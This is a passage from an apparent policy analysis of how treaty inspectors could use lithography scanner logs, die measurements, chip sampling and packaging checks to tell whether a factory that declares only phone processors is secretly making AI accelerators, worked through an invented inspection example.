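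Scanner records don't help identify either marker, because manufacturers add the HBM later and the log doesn't describe the circuits. An inspector with only the log therefore has nearly as much difficulty as the inspector at the gate, although the log contains many more clues.

Even for finished chips, "easily" is a little optimistic. Phone processors also have matrix circuits, usually in a small block called an NPU (neural processing unit), and the draft's definition of AI chips includes NPUs. A phone processor isn't designed primarily for AI, so it should fall outside the definition. But the annex would need a threshold for the amount of matrix circuitry or memory, and a designer who knew the threshold could stay just below it.

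### What other verification studies propose

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Six include some tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories. The others focus on what happens to chips later. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) arranges its main methods in layers based on the chips, the equipment around them and personnel. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) focuses mostly on computations in data centres.

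Chip factories are attractive to inspect because there are so few. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 that make cutting-edge AI chips. They rate physical inspection of these factories, with inventory audits, cameras and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also rates physical inspection as possible today, though labour-intensive.

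*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) is more cautious and rates factory inspections at only medium readiness, meaning that they would take significant effort to put into practice. The inspections it describes can include checking that a factory makes only authorised chip designs, which is much harder than counting chips and may explain the lower rating. The paper gives a high rating to verifying that a factory has shut down. That makes sense because satellite images and electricity use can show that a factory is idle without anyone needing to know what it used to make.

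In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues give the most detailed suggestions for what inspectors would look at. They want inspections to establish the "quantity and nature" of the chips, and they argue that if inspectors find EUV scanners, it is relatively easy to know what kinds of chips the site could make. But SMIC's 7 nm-class chips show that a site without EUV may be more capable than it looks, and in any case a site's machines only limit what it can make.

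Wasil and colleagues would also use the number of lithography machines to calculate an upper limit on output. This is a sound way to limit estimates of quantity. A scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour without a break makes 198,000 exposures in a 30-day month. If each wafer needs 80 exposures, ten such scanners can finish at most about 25,000 wafers a month. The limit is the same whether the wafers carry phone processors or accelerators.

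Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, comes closest to proposing that inspectors examine the scanners. To catch a factory that under-reports its production, Baker suggests counting output with instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supply, monitoring purchases of materials, and checking what leaves the site. In a footnote, Baker also raises the possibility of inspecting the machines directly to verify that they build required security features into AI chips. Baker warns that this could be much more difficult and disruptive than inspecting finished chips, and could raise stronger concerns about secrecy.

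The warning is about examining machines, and copying an exposure log should disturb production far less. The concern about secrecy applies more directly to logs. Baker also assumes in his cost estimates that inspectors can verify production levels without interrupting the factory, and notes that costs could otherwise be much higher.

None of these studies specifies scanner recipes as evidence for inspectors to collect, or reports testing whether anyone can infer a process node or product from them. The closest experiment discussed so far, van Garderen's thesis on predicting overlay, didn't try to identify either one.

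### An inspection of a factory that declares only phone chips

In this invented example, a factory runs one 7 nm-class process on immersion scanners and declares that it makes only two products, both phone processors. Its logs for the past four months cover 1,600 lots. It agrees to release them in four steps, and the inspector has to justify each new request. The verification studies discuss secrecy only in general terms, so the trade secrets assigned to each step are inferences from what the records contain.

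The factory first releases the lot ID, reticle ID and time of every exposure. The inspector sorts the lots by the reticles they share and finds four groups:

- Group A has 800 lots.
- Group B has 500 lots and its own set of reticles.
- Group C has 250 lots and shares all but three of its reticles with group A, so it is probably a revised version of the same chip.
- Group D has 50 lots and shares no product reticles with the others.

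The two declared processors account for groups A, B and C. Group D looks like a third product. It could be legitimate, such as a prototype of next year's phone processor or a set of test wafers, but the inspector can now ask about a specific 3 percent of the factory's lots.

The scanner records also reveal how many wafers the factory makes of each product, when production rose or fell, and how often a designer had to correct the masks. A customer's competitors would like to know all of this. The factory could replace each reticle ID with a random code, always using the same code for the same reticle. The inspector could still form the same groups and see the production volumes, but couldn't trace a code to a mask order without the factory's help.

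The second release adds the position and size of every exposure field. In groups A and C, the fields are spaced 21.4 × 31.3 mm apart, and the scanner prints 101 of them per wafer, including 16 incomplete fields at the edge. Group B's fields are slightly smaller, and some are also incomplete. Group D has the same spacing as group A but only 85 fields, all complete. As in the comparison of Huawei's chips, this suggests that A and C have six small dies in each field and D has one large die.

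A die that fills a field is far too big for a phone processor, so the declaration is in serious doubt. Group D could still be a server processor, and how likely it is to be an accelerator depends partly on how common accelerators are among such wafers. The group is small, but its 1,250 wafers hold about 106,000 dies. If only 26 percent work, as in the earlier yield example, about 27,600 are usable. Even if each had 1 percent of an H100's computing capacity, they would equal 276 H100s, 17 times the largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored.

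The field layout reveals die sizes, which can be used to estimate roughly what each chip costs to make. Anyone can already measure the chip in a phone that is on sale, but the die size of an unreleased chip could help a competitor learn about the upcoming product.

The third release contains the layer sequence, which lists the order of the exposures, the scanner used for each, the alignment marks and any rework. In all four groups, a handful of layers use three or four reticles each, which fits the declared 7 nm-class process. Every lot's sequence starts from a bare wafer, so no early exposures are missing. Group D follows group A's sequence up to the top of the wiring, where it has two extra coarse exposures. These could be for thicker power wiring, which fits either an accelerator or a large server processor.

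The sequence of exposures in scanner records is sensitive because it shows how a factory's engineers divide fine patterns between masks, which layers they have trouble with, and which scanners they trust for the critical exposures. Laboratories can already reconstruct much of the mask sequence from a finished chip, but rework and the choice of scanner leave hardly any trace in the product.

Finally, the factory releases its illumination settings and doses. Group D's settings closely match group A's on their shared layers, which is more evidence that both use the same process. With reference records, the inspector might also be able to identify which 7 nm-class process it was. The settings add almost no information about group D's purpose.

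Yet these settings are probably the most valuable secret in the log. According to SemiAnalysis' *embracing chaos the imperfect art*, the industry spends tens of billions of dollars on tools to measure variation, and factories use the results to adjust their processes for individual wafers, designs and machines. A competitor with the same scanners could use the recipes to skip some of that work. (These adjustments also mean that small differences between D's settings and A's would be normal and not a sign of an accelerator.)

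For this factory, the inspector should stop after the second release. By then, the inspector has nearly all the evidence the log contains about the product, and the factory has not yet revealed how its process works. The last two releases are worth requesting when the node is in dispute, for example if the factory wants to sell chips outside the treaty and says they were made on a node older than 28 nm.

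The treaty's supporters would have their own reason to protect the recipes. Article VI restricts the transfer of equipment for making AI chips, and Article VIII restricts research that advances the chips' fabrication. An inspector who leaked a good recipe could help another country make the chips that the treaty is supposed to control.

The second release would not have revealed the problem if the accelerator's designer had split the chip into phone-sized dies. Group D would then have had an ordinary field layout, and the inspector would have known only that the factory made a third product.

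### Checking the wafers and chips

Three physical checks can test the suspicion about group D without any design files.

| Check | Doubt it removes | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Measure dies on a finished wafer | Whether each field holds one die or several | What the circuit does |
| Open and photograph a sample chip | Whether it has large areas of matrix circuits | How many dies go into a package, and with what memory |
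| Follow wafers to packaging | Whether the dies get HBM or join other dies | What happens to wafers that never arrive |

Measuring the dies is simple, so the inspector should do it before studying the fields at the wafer's edge or the positions of alignment marks. The cutting lanes are visible on a finished wafer, so a microscope or a good camera can distinguish six dies from one within minutes. The factory reveals only the die size, which it would also have to disclose in the second release.

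A sample chip is much better evidence of what the product is. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could take samples midway through production to check for required security features. The same samples could also show whether much of the die consists of matrix circuits. The factory doesn't have to hand over a design file, but the customer may object almost as strongly to a detailed photograph, because it reveals part of the customer's layout.

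The number of samples depends on how many lots carry the hidden product. Baker gives a formula for randomly inspecting chips in data centres, and for a single round of sampling it becomes:

number of samples = log(1 − p) / log(1 − f)

Here p is the desired chance of finding at least one violation and f is the share of items in violation. Group D makes up 3.125 percent of the lots, so an inspector needs 73 random samples for a 90 percent chance of finding it. If the inspector first groups the lots by reticle ID, four samples are enough, one from each group. If the factory is reluctant to sacrifice even four chips, the inspector could start with group D. The inspector could easily check the samples from the other groups against processors from phones on sale.

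Scanner records may be most useful to a treaty for grouping lots, because one photograph then covers hundreds of them.

Packaging is the best stage for detecting accelerators built from small dies, because that is when the dies and any HBM are combined. Koopmanschap and Barten write that only three companies make HBM and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for leading accelerators, so inspectors would have few sites to cover, though China's own supply chain would add some.

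This check happens at packaging, after the factory has printed the chips, so the factory could first store some of the wafers or send them elsewhere. The scanner log gives the inspector a wafer count to compare with deliveries. If scanners exposed 1,250 wafers through group D's reticles and the packaging plant received 1,100, the factory has to account for the other 150. Some will have broken or failed tests, and the inspector must avoid counting reworked wafers twice. But if the factory can't produce the missing wafers or any record of scrapping them, the inspector has good reason to search for them.

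### Who could interpret the records

Grouping lots by reticle ID and plotting their fields takes ordinary database skills and a little knowledge of how scanners work. Interpreting the layer sequence requires experience with similar processes, and interpreting illumination maps requires a lithography specialist. The factory's own engineers would understand the records best, but they work for the company under inspection. Former engineers from other companies would be more independent, although the factory might worry that they would go on to work for a competitor.

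ChinaTalk's *Lithography* points out that ASML accounts for every scanner, so no Chinese company can run one in secret. With a list of a site's scanners from ASML, an inspector could check whether the factory had provided logs for all of them.

ASML also has much better analytical tools than an inspector would. SEMI describes how ASML combines a scanner's focus, alignment and height measurements with a model built from the chip's design to find the parts of the pattern most likely to fail. An inspector without the design couldn't repeat that analysis, even with the same measurements.

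@lithos_graphein, who has worked in lithography for 30 years, wrote in November 2026 that scanners also hold machine data that even the factories running them can't see. The author says that ASML relies on this data to improve its machines and that a Chinese toolmaker with access to it could build its own advanced scanners. The claim is part of an argument against the MATCH Act, so the author has some reason to emphasise the danger. But if it is even partly right, ASML and the Dutch and American governments would be very reluctant to share the data with the treaty's inspectorate, which would include Chinese officials.

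The inspector doesn't need the hidden data for the example above, because the factory must already have the reticle IDs, field positions and layer sequence it uses to make the chips. The hidden data might help answer finer questions, such as how well a scanner held its overlay, but the answers would be little help in determining whether a wafer carries AI chips.

The illumination and dose settings could perhaps stay secret while inspectors used them. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both sides, that runs computations without exposing private data. Their proposal is for AI workloads, but a similar system could compare a factory's recipes with reference records and report only whether they matched. The two governments would have to agree on the software and on how close a match should be, and a company would have to supply the reference recipes.

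They would also need to know how often such a comparison gives the wrong answer. A foundry could measure this with its own archives, since it knows what every wafer was. It could remove the product and layer names from its logs, replace the reticle IDs with random codes, and ask outside analysts to identify the node and product type for each group of lots. The foundry should score node and product type separately, because a good result on node could hide a poor one on product type. The test should also include logs from a factory whose records the analysts have never seen, or they might succeed only by learning one company's habits.
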